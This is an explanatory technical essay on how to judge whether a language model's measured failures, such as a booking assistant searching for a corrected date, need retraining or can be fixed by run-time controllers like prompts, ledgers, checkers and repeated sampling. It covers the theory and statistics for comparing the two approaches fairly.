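# Fixing a language model's measured failure from outside or by retraining: how to tell whether retraining is necessary

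## Two ways to fix a measured failure, and what "necessary" means

Language models are programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece, and they make some mistakes often enough to measure. A measured failure is an unwanted pattern in a model's output with a defined set of test cases, a scoring rule and a failure rate. Developers can lower that rate in two ways. They can leave the model unchanged and add a controller, which is anything placed around the model that changes the whole system's output, or they can retrain the model so that it behaves differently. People often say that a failure "needs" retraining. That claim can have an exact meaning, and it is much harder to show that retraining is necessary than to show that it isn't.

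### A booking assistant that keeps the old date

Suppose a user asks for a train on Thursday, then says that Friday would suit better, and the assistant still searches the timetable for Thursday. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) measured failures of this type by having language models talk to a simulated user and write database queries for MultiWOZ, a standard collection of dialogues about hotels, trains and restaurants. When the user had named both an old and a new value for the same item, Qwen-7B, a small open model, searched for the old value in 29 of 753 cases (3.9%), and Llama-8B in 121 of 884 (13.7%). Voice assistants make the same kind of mistake. In an example from *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, models read back a resort reservation with the wrong dates after several spoken corrections.

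Dokme and Heck's remedy is a controller that leaves the model's weights unchanged. After the model writes a query, the controller uses the model's internal signals to estimate which search conditions the query should contain. It adds or deletes conditions to match, and fills in any new ones with the latest value the user stated. It replaces an existing value only if the user later gave a different one in a sentence that signals a change of mind. Across five models, the share of fully correct queries rose from 31.8% to 62.1%, and the share of conversations that reached the user's goal rose from 27.2% to 37.1%. These averages cover every kind of wrong query, and only 355 of the controller's 21,591 edits swapped one value for another, so the gains are weak evidence about stale dates in particular.

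The nearest example of retraining concerns a failure similar to the stale date. A user withdraws a formatting rule, such as writing every answer in capitals, and the model keeps applying it. Varshney and Yadav (2026) call this relapse in *StateWise*, where they tried to train it out of Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained the model on examples of listing the rules in force and answering in line with them, and then on its own correct answers. The model learned to list the rules almost perfectly on familiar rule types, but its relapse rate on a held-out test rose from 13.0% to 24.6%. They then added a stage that trained the model to prefer the better answer in each of 931 pairs, most of which contrasted an answer that obeyed a withdrawn rule with one that did not. Relapse fell to 9.4%, but accuracy on IFEval, a general test of instruction following, also fell by 6.5 points.

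### What retraining changes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Lin, Sheng and colleagues (2024) give the standard formula for the probability of an output y = (y₁, …, y_N) after an input x:

p_θ(y | x) = p_θ(y₁ | x) · p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p_θ(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_{N−1})

Here θ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers inside the model that turn an input into a probability for each possible next token. The system picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The output therefore depends on the weights, which retraining changes, and on the input and the rule for picking tokens.

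Pretraining, the first and largest stage, adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. *Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (2026) describes a widely used version in which the model answers the same question several times. Training then compares each reward with the group's average and adjusts the weights to favour answers with above-average rewards.

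Developmental retraining, which is not a standard term, means any change to a model's weights made through its training, whether in the pretraining data, the order of the stages, the fine-tuning or the reinforcement learning. Both retraining and outside fixes are widely used. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the initial stage and from extra computation when the model is used.

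### What counts as a controller

A controller is anything that changes a system's outputs at run time while the weights of the model that writes them stay fixed. A model in that position is a frozen model. The main kinds are these:

- A prompt adds instructions or examples to the input.
- A ledger keeps a record, outside the model, of what the user currently wants, and a program writes it into each request.
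- A decoding rule restricts or reweights the tokens that may come next, for instance so that the output fits a data format.
- Calibration estimates the model's bias towards certain answers, sometimes by feeding it an empty input such as "N/A", and corrects for it.
- A checker tests the finished output and then repairs it, rejects it or asks for another.
- Repeated sampling draws several outputs and selects one by vote or by score.
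- A scaffold is a program that calls the model several times, routes its outputs or gives it tools.
- Activation steering adds to or alters the model's internal signals while it runs.

Authors use "scaffold" differently. Lin and colleagues, for example, use it only for programs that give the model tools, not for those that just sample repeatedly.

A controller requires extra work for every task, prompt or input, as *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) points out, while the work of training is mostly done once. The extra work can take very little time. Dokme and Heck's controller adds 5 to 7 milliseconds to a decision that takes the model itself 655 to 1,202 milliseconds. Varshney and Yadav's three training stages took about two and a half hours on two graphics processors.

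A few cases are borderline. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers insert into a model and train while leaving the original weights unchanged. It counts as retraining because the extra weights become part of the model that writes the output. A separately trained checker or steering network counts as a controller because it leaves that model unchanged. The number of added weights doesn't matter. Dokme and Heck draw the line in the same place. They put an adapter for one of their 7-billion-weight models at about 20 million weights, while one of the rival fixes they allowed, a separate small model that tracks what the user wants, has 60.5 million. The tracker doesn't fit the definition of a controller neatly, since the program builds the query from the tracker's output rather than from the main model's draft. Anyone who counts it as a controller should also report how much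 of the output it writes.

In prompt tuning, developers train a string of numbers, rather than words, that goes in front of the input. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, classes this with model training because it needs a training set and access to the model's internals. But the model's weights stay frozen, so prompt tuning is a controller by the definition above. Some developers train a model to work well inside controllers, as in *Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers*. This combines retraining with a controller, so its success doesn't show whether the controller alone would have been enough.

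### A definition of necessity

Let F(M, c, D) be the failure rate of model M with controller c on a set of cases D. Choose a target rate e, a cost limit b and a limit h on harm to other tasks. Retraining is unnecessary, for those choices, if there is some controller c with

cost(c) ≤ b, harm(c) ≤ h and F(M, c, D) ≤ e.

Retraining is necessary if no such controller exists. The empty controller, which changes nothing, also counts, so if the target is 5%, Qwen-7B's stale values, at 3.9%, need no fix.

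Every term in the definition matters, as one strong controller shows. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, studied relapse in programming dialogues, where a user asks for an extra helper function in each solution and later withdraws the request. An 8-billion-weight Qwen model kept writing the function in up to 40.3% of cases. Zhu's program records the user's requirements and, before the model answers, rewrites the ones still in force as a single new specification. With it, relapse fell to 0 in 2,968. That meets a target of 1%, so retraining is not necessary for that target.

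But the program uses 1.49 times as many tokens, so a limit of 1.2 times would rule it out. In one experiment it also lowered the task score by 3.4 points, which a strict limit on harm would not allow. In 6.7% to 10.6% of runs, the model's answer could not be read as code, and Zhu left those runs out of the relapse rate. Counting them as failures would put the controller above a target of 5%. The result also depends on the model, since two stronger ones showed no relapse even without the ledger.

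Under this definition, whether retraining is necessary and whether it works are separate questions, so there are four possible outcomes. Varshney and Yadav's results can illustrate all four. On new dialogues with familiar rule types, the untouched Llama model had a relapse rate of 11.0%. A ledger that listed only the rules in force lowered the rate to 8.4%, and the full course of retraining lowered it to 4.2%.

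| Target relapse rate | Allowed loss on IFEval | Ledger (8.4%) | Retrained model (4.2%) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | any | meets it | meets it | both suffice |
| 10% | 2 points | meets it | loses 6.5 points | only the controller suffices |
| 5% | any | misses it | meets it | only retraining suffices |
| 2% | any | misses it | misses it | neither suffices |

Every row uses the same measurements, and only the demands change. Varshney and Yadav gave the ledger a perfect record of the user's edits, which a real program would have to infer. They did not run it on IFEval, so the second row assumes that a developer would switch it off for single requests. The uncertainty intervals are wide enough that only the last row is secure. In the third row, "only retraining suffices" means only that one particular ledger fell short.

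### Why a failed controller proves little

Retraining is unnecessary under the stated conditions if at least one controller within the limits works, so a single success is enough to settle the question. Showing that retraining is necessary requires ruling out *every* controller within the limits, and failed attempts, however many, do not do that.

Before training anything, Varshney and Yadav prompted the unmodified Llama model to write out the rules in force before each answer. Relapse rose from 10.9% to 16.2%, the share of conversations without any error fell from 27.5% to 8.8%, and the model's list of rules was right 0.3% of the time. They call this result the premise for training. It is a fair reason to try training, but it shows only that one prompt failed. Their own ledger, which is also a controller, raised the share of error-free conversations on the held-out test from 29.0% to 39.0%,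 about the same as the retrained model's 37.0%.

Controllers that look almost alike can behave very differently. When Varshney and Yadav's ledger also listed the withdrawn rules, under a heading with an instruction not to follow them, held-out relapse was 38.0%, compared with 14.8% when the ledger left them out. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) reports a larger difference in a small test with 35 runs per condition. Models followed a withdrawn rule in 2.9% of runs with the dialogue alone, in 74.3% when a program inserted an out-of-date ledger, and in none when the ledger was current. Someone who tested only the out-of-date ledger would have concluded that ledgers make the problem worse.

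The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) says that a model's observed abilities depend on how one queries it. A failed prompt may therefore be a failure of elicitation, which means getting a model to reliably show a behaviour it can already produce. If a wide and well-funded search still finds no outside fix, it becomes more plausible that retraining is necessary, but proof would take an argument about all controllers of a given kind at once. That argument would have to concern the outputs a fixed model can reach. Dingler describes prompting as a search among those outputs and fine-tuning as a way to change which outputs are reachable.

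A successful test also supports only a limited conclusion. If a failure never occurs in n independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts its highest plausible rate at about 3/n, which is 0.1% for Zhu's 2,968 trials. That bound applies to one model on short Python tasks with scripted dialogues in Chinese. It doesn't show whether the same ledger would work for travel bookings, which are a different D.

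### Necessary, better, and caused by training

"Retraining is better" is a much weaker claim than "retraining is necessary", and whether it holds depends on what one measures. On the held-out test, Varshney and Yadav's retrained model relapsed less than the ledger (9.4% against 14.8%), but the ledger scored four points higher on following the rules still in force. Two fixes can both meet the target and still differ in cost or side effects, and ranking them fairly requires giving each the same resources.

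How a failure is fixed does not settle whether training caused it. Glasses correct short sight even though the fault is in the eye. Dokme and Heck's results on stale values show that the same holds for language models. They took the conversations in which a model had searched for the old value, blocked its access to the passage where the user first named that value, and had it write the query again. This corrected 17 of Qwen-7B's 29 errors and 47 of Llama-8B's 121, compared with 3 and 8 when they blocked a random passage. So the old mention in the input does cause some of the errors. Yet Qwen-7B had an old mention in its input in all 753 cases and searched for the new value alone in 692 of them. What a model does with the old mention depends on its weights, which training produced. The input and the weights cause the error together, so removing it through the input does not rule out the weights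 as a cause.

Some failures begin outside the model's weights. Dingler recounts that in May 2025 an unreviewed change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok bot put politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing the prompt and requiring review of changes to it. The evidence that the prompt caused the failure is the record of that unreviewed change, not the fact that changing the prompt was enough to fix it.

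To show that training causes a failure, one has to vary the training and hold everything else fixed. Varshney and Yadav did this, and relapse rose from 13.0% to 24.6% on the same test after their first two training stages, which is good evidence that this training made the failure worse. It doesn't show that only more training could fix the worsened model, and they never tested that model with the ledger.

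## Theory: what a frozen model can and cannot be made to output

Whether any controller of a given kind could fix a failure depends on which outputs the frozen model can be made to produce. In control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how far inputs can steer a system, the set of outputs that permitted inputs can produce is called the reachable set. Prompting searches within a frozen model's reachable set, while training changes the set.

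In the literal sense, a frozen language model can output almost any text. It turns its internal scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which never returns exactly zero. Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that every possible text therefore has some probability after every prompt. A useful definition of what a model can output needs a threshold, for example that the output must be the model's first choice or must appear within a given number of attempts.

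### Searching for a prompt that works

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, used the first kind of threshold. They had each model always pick its most likely next token, and counted a token as reachable if some prompt placed before a passage made the model pick it. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and used search algorithms to find prompts of up to ten tokens. For all three models, the largest of which has 40 billion weights, they could reach the token that came next in the article over 97% of the time, and the 75 tokens that the model ranked highest at least 85% of the time. When they drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, the figure for Falcon-7b fell to 46%. But prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of its least likely tokens its first choice, so a low starting probability is poor evidence that an output is out of reach.

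A prompt that works proves that an output is reachable, but a failed search doesn't prove the opposite, so these percentages are lower bounds. To prove that something is unreachable, Bhargava and colleagues turned to self-attention, the operation through which a model passes information between tokens. The output of an attention layer is a sum of two parts, one from the passage and one from the prompt. Suppose the passage pushes the output away from the target by a distance d. The prompt has to cancel that push, and its influence has a ceiling that grows with its length. If

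d > k · γ,

then no prompt of k tokens can reach the target, where γ is a number that one can calculate from the layer's weights and the passage. This is the sort of result that a proof of necessity requires, since it covers all prompts of a given length at once. But it concerns a single attention layer, and a language model stacks dozens of them with other operations in between. The experiments cover single tokens too, whereas a measured failure usually concerns a whole answer.

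### Apple's test of controllability

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, extended the idea to whole answers. It scores each answer on a property such as length or formality and divides the possible scores into N bins. A bin counts as reachable from a given opening of the conversation if the answer to a randomly drawn request scores in that bin with probability at least p.

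The number of samples this takes follows from a short argument. The chance that one such bin is still empty after m samples is at most (1 − p)^m, so the chance that any of them is still empty is at most N(1 − p)^m. Keeping that below a small number δ requires

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p).

The theorem also requires at least N samples. With two bins, and p and δ both at 5%, 72 samples are enough. For complicated properties N becomes very large, so Cheng and colleagues suggest using two bins instead, such as safe and unsafe. A measured failure already has two bins, because its scoring rule sorts answers into acceptable and unacceptable. The argument does not depend on how the model works inside.

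A bin is controllable if the model can reach it from nearly all openings (at least 90% in these experiments). The researchers estimate the controllable set by sampling many openings and keeping only the bins the model reached from every one. They tested three models with three to four billion weights. The table gives the controllable share of each range when the first request included five worked examples and the conversation ran for up to five turns.

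| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a given formality | not all | all | all |
| String of 1 to 10 characters | under 80% | under 80% | 80% |
| Sentence with a given average word length | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or an odd number | not all | all | not all |

Without the worked examples, no model covered the whole formality range, even though the user's feedback stated both the requested and produced scores. Control over formality improved with size across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, but even the largest missed the requested score by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random answers would miss by 0.33. The study leaves out the much larger commercial models that most people use, as The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly* points out.

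SmolLM3-3B had high average accuracy on the task of producing even or odd numbers, although The Decoder reported that it failed completely. It still doesn't count as controllable, because if there is a single opening from which it never gives an odd number, for example, the estimated set excludes odd numbers. Conversely, an output can be reachable without anyone knowing which request will produce it. Two image generators produced pictures at every level of colour saturation, but the level they produced had almost no correlation with the level requested (below 0.1).

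Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only for the requests, openings and scoring program that the tester chose. Qwen3-4B's 7% on word length therefore shows only that one request template rarely works, and a different template might do much better. The method can establish, with a known margin of error, that a particular controller fails, but it cannot show that retraining is necessary, because another controller might succeed.

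### Drawing several outputs and choosing one

Repeated sampling doesn't need a better prompt. Suppose each output is acceptable with probability p, independently of the others. All n outputs are unacceptable with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is acceptable, known as coverage, is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each output is acceptable with probability p = 0.2, at least one of eight independent outputs is acceptable with probability 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83.

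The formula applies to one case at a time, and averaging p over a test set first overestimates coverage. If p is 0.4 in half the cases and zero in the other half, the average is still 0.2, but coverage with eight samples is only 0.49, and more samples can never raise it above 0.5. A model that ignores corrections in 20% of runs on each dialogue has the same failure rate as one that always ignores them in 20% of dialogues, but the two problems are very different.

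Coverage also assumes that something can recognise the acceptable output. Add a checker to the invented case that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and return the first output it accepts. On each draw:

- the checker accepts a right answer with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
- it accepts a wrong answer with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- it rejects the output with probability 0.74.

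The checker rejects all eight draws with probability 0.74⁸ = 0.09. Otherwise the system returns an answer, which is right with probability 0.18/0.26 = 0.69. So the system returns a right answer 63% of the time, a wrong answer 28% of the time and no answer 9% of the time. The failure rate is 28% or 37%, depending on whether the scoring rule counts a missing answer as a failure.

Drawing more samples only removes cases where the checker accepts no answer. Success cannot pass 69% with any number of samples, because only 69% of the outputs the checker accepts are right. The checker sets this limit, not the model. If it accepted only 1% of wrong answers, the same eight draws would give 78% success and 3% error, and the ceiling would rise to 96%. Some failures are easy to check for. For example, a program that has the latest date can compare it with the date in a database query and will hardly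 ever be wrong. Judging whether an essay follows a change of tone is much harder. A checker that accepts the same wrong answer every time would also violate the assumption that its mistakes are independent.

### What reinforcement learning does to the same probabilities

Reinforcement learning on language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training looks for new output probabilities that maximise

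average reward − β · KL(new, old).

KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, namely the average under the new model of log(new(y)/old(y)). The number β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot improve the total, so reward(y) − β · log(new(y)/old(y)) must be the same for every output. Solving for new(y) gives

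new(y) ∝ old(y) · exp(reward(y)/β).

Li and Liu use this known result to show what such training can do. The training multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so an output with zero probability stays at zero. If the reward is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 otherwise, training multiplies the odds of an acceptable answer by exp(1/β). With β = 0.25, the factor is about 55, which raises the invented model's share of acceptable answers from 20% to 93%.

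A controller can produce exactly the trained model's distribution from the frozen model. It draws an output y, keeps it with probability exp((reward(y) − highest possible reward)/β), and otherwise draws again. The chance of drawing and then keeping y is proportional to old(y) · exp(reward(y)/β), which is the formula for the trained model. In the example, the controller keeps every right answer and 1.8% of wrong ones, and needs 4.7 draws per answer on average. So when training of this kind fixes a failure, repeated sampling could in principle have fixed it too.

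There are two practical obstacles. First, the controller needs the reward at run time. Developers can score answers against a key during training, but a deployed system has no key and has to rely on a checker. Second, it can take too many draws to get an acceptable answer. If such an answer has a probability of one in a million, matching a trained model that succeeds half the time takes about 500,000 draws per answer.

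Training faces the same difficulty at the start, because it cannot reward a success that never appears in its samples. A million training samples would contain at least one success with probability 0.63. But once training has made success slightly more common, the next one comes sooner, and the finished model needs only a single draw, whereas the frozen model needs the full number of draws for every answer. Under the definition of necessity, this difference concerns the cost limit b rather than what the frozen model can output, and experiments that compare sampling with reinforcement learning have to determine when training is more efficient.

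### Eliciting a capability or creating one

A small change in β can have a large effect. An answer that had a probability of 0.1% before training rises to 13% when β = 0.2 and to 96% when β = 0.1. Anyone who looked only at the model's first answers would conclude that training had taught it something new. Li and Liu argue that training of this kind is often just another means of *elicitation*. They use *creation* only for training that changes the "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget.

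Behaviours can be sorted by how hard they are for a model to reach. The original model produces some reliably, and others only when one draws many samples. Training that strengthens either kind is elicitation. Other behaviours are harder to reach because they require a long series of steps that are each unlikely. The hardest appear in neither the model's own samples nor the training examples, so ordinary training has no instances to learn from. The type of training doesn't determine whether a behaviour is elicited or new. Fine-tuning can introduce new behaviour if a stronger model or a search program wrote the examples, and reinforcement learning may only amplify behaviour the model already had.

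Li and Liu concede that accessible support has no unique estimator, and they report no experiments. The obvious way for a developer to apply this test is to sample from the original model and check whether the behaviour appears. Suppose its probability is 0.1%. A laboratory that draws 100 samples has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, so it will probably report that training created the capability. A laboratory that draws 10,000 will almost certainly see it and report elicitation. A better prompt could also change the result. The distinction is therefore sound as a matter of degree, and a developer can use it by reporting the estimated probability together with the prompt and the number of samples, without which a claim of "creation" is not very informative.

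The distinction also doesn't match the choice between a controller and retraining. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. The probability of a complete solution is 0.5²⁰, about one in a million, which puts it behind a barrier. But a scaffold that can check each step and repeat the failed ones needs only about 40 single-step attempts. Li and Liu list search, verifiers and tools among the ways across a barrier, and all of these can run around a frozen model. Conversely, the original model may already be capable of a behaviour but need too much sampling to produce it every time.

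Relapse to a withdrawn rule is easier to classify. Before any training, the Llama model in Varshney and Yadav's experiments avoided it about 87% of the time on the held-out test, so the model could generally produce the right behaviour without retraining. The average doesn't show whether that behaviour had a probability near zero in some dialogues.

### Can a prompt do what fine-tuning does?

Sharma (2025), in *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, offers a theorem that seems to settle the question in favour of controllers. For any fine-tuned model and any tolerance ε, there is a prompt that brings the original model's output probabilities within ε of the fine-tuned model's. The proof has three steps:

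1. A fine-tuned model carries out a computation.
2. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can carry out any computation if it has unlimited resources.
3. A prompt that contains the fine-tuning examples tells the original model which computation to carry out.

The theorem assumes unlimited computing power and prompt length, and access to the fine-tuning data. It also assumes that the original model can simulate any computation with its existing weights, and the result depends most on this assumption. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that earlier proofs of what prompts can do either build a transformer for the purpose or use prompts made of numbers instead of words. A model that learned its weights by predicting text may be unable to simulate every computation. Sharma's bounds for limited data also contain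 a leftover error, η, for the model's imperfect learning from examples in its prompt. Sharma assumes that η is small but gives no upper limit for it.

The amounts of data are just as unrealistic. In Sharma's example, with 100 contexts, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.1, the prompt needs 4.6 billion samples. The longest prompt in the paper is a million tokens, which would be 4,600 times too short even if each sample took up a single token. Sharma describes this requirement as a worst case that retrieving relevant examples would reduce. The derivation in the appendix gives a requirement that grows with the square of the vocabulary size, but the paper then writes it as linear growth. The samples also have to come from the fine-tuned model's probabilities, so somebody must already have done the fine-tuning. The paper gives no experiment to support its practical claim that 30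 good examples in a prompt can nearly match fine-tuning on 50,000. The theorem is best read as a warning that no simple argument can show prompts to be weaker than fine-tuning once resources are unlimited.

With the weights held to what they are, there are real limits. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prove that prompts, including prompts made of numbers, are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning. The reason lies in how attention divides its weight. A layer gives each token j a score s_j and then a weight of

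exp(s_j) / (exp(s_prompt) + Σ exp(s_i)),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the user's text. Adding a prompt makes the denominator larger, but the ratio between two tokens in the user's text stays at exp(s_j)/exp(s_k). Suppose a layer gives "Thursday" a weight of 0.6 and the later "Friday" 0.3. A prompt that absorbs half of the attention reduces them to 0.3 and 0.15, and Thursday still counts for twice as much. Beyond that, the prompt can only add a bias of its own to the layer's output. Fine-tuning can change the scores themselves, and Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot teach a model tasks that need new patterns of attention.

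An instruction to use the latest date may still work. The bias added in one layer changes the next layer's input, and the model may already have learned an attention pattern that the instruction can activate. The same three researchers later published a more favorable result for prompting, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024). The two results are compatible because the later one shows that some weights exist that would let prompts do nearly anything within a class of tasks, not that a given model has such weights. Yu and colleagues list it among proofs about specially designed transformers.

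Other proofs use very small cases. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) gives a dataset of two examples, sharing one token, that a one-layer transformer with fixed weights cannot memorise through prompt tuning. It fails because the outputs for the shared token are tied together across the two examples, not because there are too few trainable parameters.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) uses a coin example to show how pretraining limits what a prompt can do. A model trained to predict the tosses of coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 in effect learns to count heads and tails. If it is then used where there are only two kinds of coin, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time, the right forecast after a long run of heads settles at 80%. The model's forecast instead keeps moving towards 100%, whatever tosses are put in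 the prompt, because they only add to the counts. In experiments, prompts made of numbers rather than tosses improved the predictions but did not get past this limit. Fine-tuning the weights is more flexible because it can change how the model updates its forecast.

Yu and colleagues give the most recent results on ordinary text prompts. Part of their argument is simple counting. If the vocabulary has T tokens, there are T^L possible answers of length L but only about T^k prompts of length k. When the model always picks its most likely token, each prompt leads to one answer for a given query. So if k is smaller than L, some answers have no prompt. They also prove the following:

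- A prompt much shorter than the answer has little effect on the average probability of the answer's tokens, because its influence fades as the answer gets longer.
- A prompt that is far too long drowns out the query, and the model then tends to give the same answer to every query that has the same length and last token.
- For some sets of queries, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers, even with prompts whose length may grow as any fixed power of the answer length.

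They recommend keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's, which can avoid the first two problems for some transformers. The proofs establish that these effects appear at some length, but not what that length is for a particular commercial model.

Deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is NP-complete, even for a single query and answer. This means one can check a proposed prompt quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. The proof uses transformers built to make the problem hard, so it doesn't contradict the easy successes of Bhargava and colleagues. But it means that no known method can efficiently certify, for models in general, that a search for a prompt missed nothing.

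The other result, from Yu and colleagues, is that the number of cases used to find a prompt must grow in proportion to the prompt's length if its success is to carry over to new cases. For a search over every possible 100-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000, their formula requires about 890,000 cases to guarantee that the measured success rate is within ten percentage points of the true one. A developer who picks the prompt first and then tests it on fresh cases needs only about 180 for the same accuracy.

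### What theory leaves to experiment

These limits apply to prompts, not to controllers in general. A program that overwrites the model's answer can output anything, so Bhargava and colleagues exclude it from their definition. No theorem about prompts covers Dokme and Heck's controller, which edits database queries after the model has written them. Activation steering is hard to distinguish from training even in theory, because adding a constant signal to a layer has the same effect as changing the layer's bias term, which is one of its weights. A proof that retraining is necessary would have to cover all of these controllers, and no existing theorem does. Theory can show only that retraining is necessary relative to one class of controllers, such as text prompts below a certain length.

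A developer has to measure the quantities in the sampling formulas. The probability p needs a separate estimate for each type of case, because an average hides the types for which sampling is hopeless. The checker's acceptance rates have to be measured on outputs of the model in question, since a checker that catches artificial errors may miss the model's own. Very low probabilities take many samples to establish. By the 3/n rule, a developer needs about 3,000 samples for a single dialogue, all of them failures, to put the chance of an acceptable answer below 0.1%, and the result holds only for that prompt.

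## How to run a fair comparison

To find out whether a controller is good enough, a developer tests it against the target failure rate. To find out whether it is as good as retraining, the developer tests both fixes on the same cases. One trial can answer both questions, provided the developer settles the rules before seeing any results. For the booking assistant that keeps searching for the old date, the steps could be:

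1. Define the failure. The test set might be 1,000 dialogues in which the user changes a date, and a failure might be any timetable search that uses the old one. The definition also has to cover outputs that a program cannot read.
2. Choose the target rate, the run-time budget, the largest acceptable loss on other tasks, and the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest shortfall against retraining that the developer will accept.
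3. Develop both fixes with equal effort, using dialogues that are not in the test set.
4. Run four arms, or test conditions, on the same dialogues: the unmodified model, the model with the controller, the retrained model, and the retrained model with the controller.
5. Add a sham controller, which has the form and cost of the real one but lacks its supposed active content. Also run the unmodified model with as many attempts per case as the controller uses.
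6. Test every arm on unrelated tasks too, and count the errors that each fix adds as well as those it removes.

Small details in the definition of failure can decide the result, as the unreadable answers did for Zhu's ledger. A developer who chooses the definition after seeing the results can choose one that supports the conclusion they want.

### Equal effort and fresh cases

Rewriting a prompt takes less time and compute than retraining a model, so the two fixes rarely get equal effort by default. Two versions of the same controller can perform very differently, as Varshney and Yadav's ledgers did, so a team that tries one ledger and ten training recipes may have tested only a bad ledger. The simplest safeguard is to give each fix the same number of versions, the same development cases and the same working hours, and to publish those details with the result.

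When a team tests many prompts and keeps the one with the lowest measured failure rate, that rate is probably too low, because the prompt was partly lucky. Suppose a team tests 20 prompts on 500 development cases, and every prompt has a true failure rate of 6%. If the prompts fail independently of one another, the best will show a rate of about 4%, and a retrained model with a true rate of 5% will look worse than that prompt even though it is better. The team can avoid this error by choosing a prompt first and then comparing it with the retrained model on fresh test cases.

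Judging a retraining recipe requires testing several models trained with it. Two training runs that follow the same recipe from different random starting points can produce models with different failure rates, so a test of one model may not show how well the recipe usually works.

### What four arms show

Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron (2025) report results for all four arms in *Humains-Junior*. They tested Phi-3.5-mini, an open model with 3.8 billion weights, on 500 questions from FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that scores whether answers stick to a supplied document. Their controller is a prompt that instructs the model to check claims against the document before it answers. Their fine-tuning taught the model to follow this kind of procedure rather than facts about any subject. The table gives the accuracy in each arm.

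| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.0% | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuned model | 55.0% | 72.7% |

The prompt added 3.5 points to the original model, which could be chance (p = 0.08), and 17.7 points to the fine-tuned one. Statisticians call the difference between these two effects the interaction:

(72.7 − 55.0) − (58.5 − 55.0) = 14.2 points.

Someone who tested the prompt and the fine-tuning only separately would have concluded that neither does much. If the target were 70% accuracy, only the two together would reach it. Fine-tuning would then be necessary with *this prompt*, although it might not be with a better one. Yaron and colleagues think the training taught the model to carry out the prompt's instructions. The results fit that explanation, but they don't show that the content of the training mattered, because no model was trained on comparable but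 irrelevant dialogues. The work is also a company's preprint about its own product.

An interaction can also go the other way when the two fixes repair the same cases, so that adding one to the other gains little. If a model fails 20% of the time, a controller reduces this to 5% and retraining reduces it to 4%, then adding the two improvements predicts an impossible failure rate of −11%, so subtracting percentages will always make these fixes seem to overlap. It is better to multiply the fractions of failures that remain. The controller leaves a quarter and retraining leaves a fifth, so if they work independently, the combination should leave a twentieth of the failures, for a rate of 1%. A combined rate well above 1% suggests that they repair the same cases, and a rate well below it suggests that one makes the other more effective. The Phi results suggest the latter even by this stricter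 check, since multiplying predicts a combined failure rate of 41.5% and the actual rate was 27.3%.

The combined arm is also worth running because a controller's effect on one model poorly predicts its effect on another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared scaffolds across several models on GAIA, a set of questions that usually take an AI assistant several steps and tools to answer. Before the experiment, the researchers recorded a prediction that scaffolds would matter more for weaker models. The effects differed between models by far more than chance would explain (p < 0.0001), but not in the predicted direction. The largest gap between scaffolds, 28 percentage points, occurred with Opus, the most capable Anthropic model tested. Retraining produces a different model, so a developer can't assume that an existing controller will keep working on it.

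### Is the controller close enough?

Suppose the developer of the booking assistant prefers the controller because it is easier to change later, and will accept a failure rate up to 2 percentage points higher in return. On 1,000 test dialogues, the controller fails 60 times and the retrained model fails 50 times.

| | Retrained model succeeds | Retrained model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Controller succeeds | 910 | 30 |
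| Controller fails | 40 | 20 |

Only the 70 dialogues on which the fixes disagree say anything about which is better. If b dialogues fail only with the controller and c fail only with retraining, out of n in total, the difference in failure rates and its standard error are

d = (b − c)/n and SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

In the example, d is 1.0 point and SE is 0.84 points, so the 95% interval, d ± 1.96 · SE, runs from −0.6 to 2.6 points. The interval includes zero, so the trial has not shown that retraining is better. It also includes values above 2 points, the largest shortfall the developer can accept, so the trial has not shown that the controller is close enough either. Reporting only that the two fixes "did not differ significantly" would be accurate but would leave out the possibility that the controller falls short by too much.

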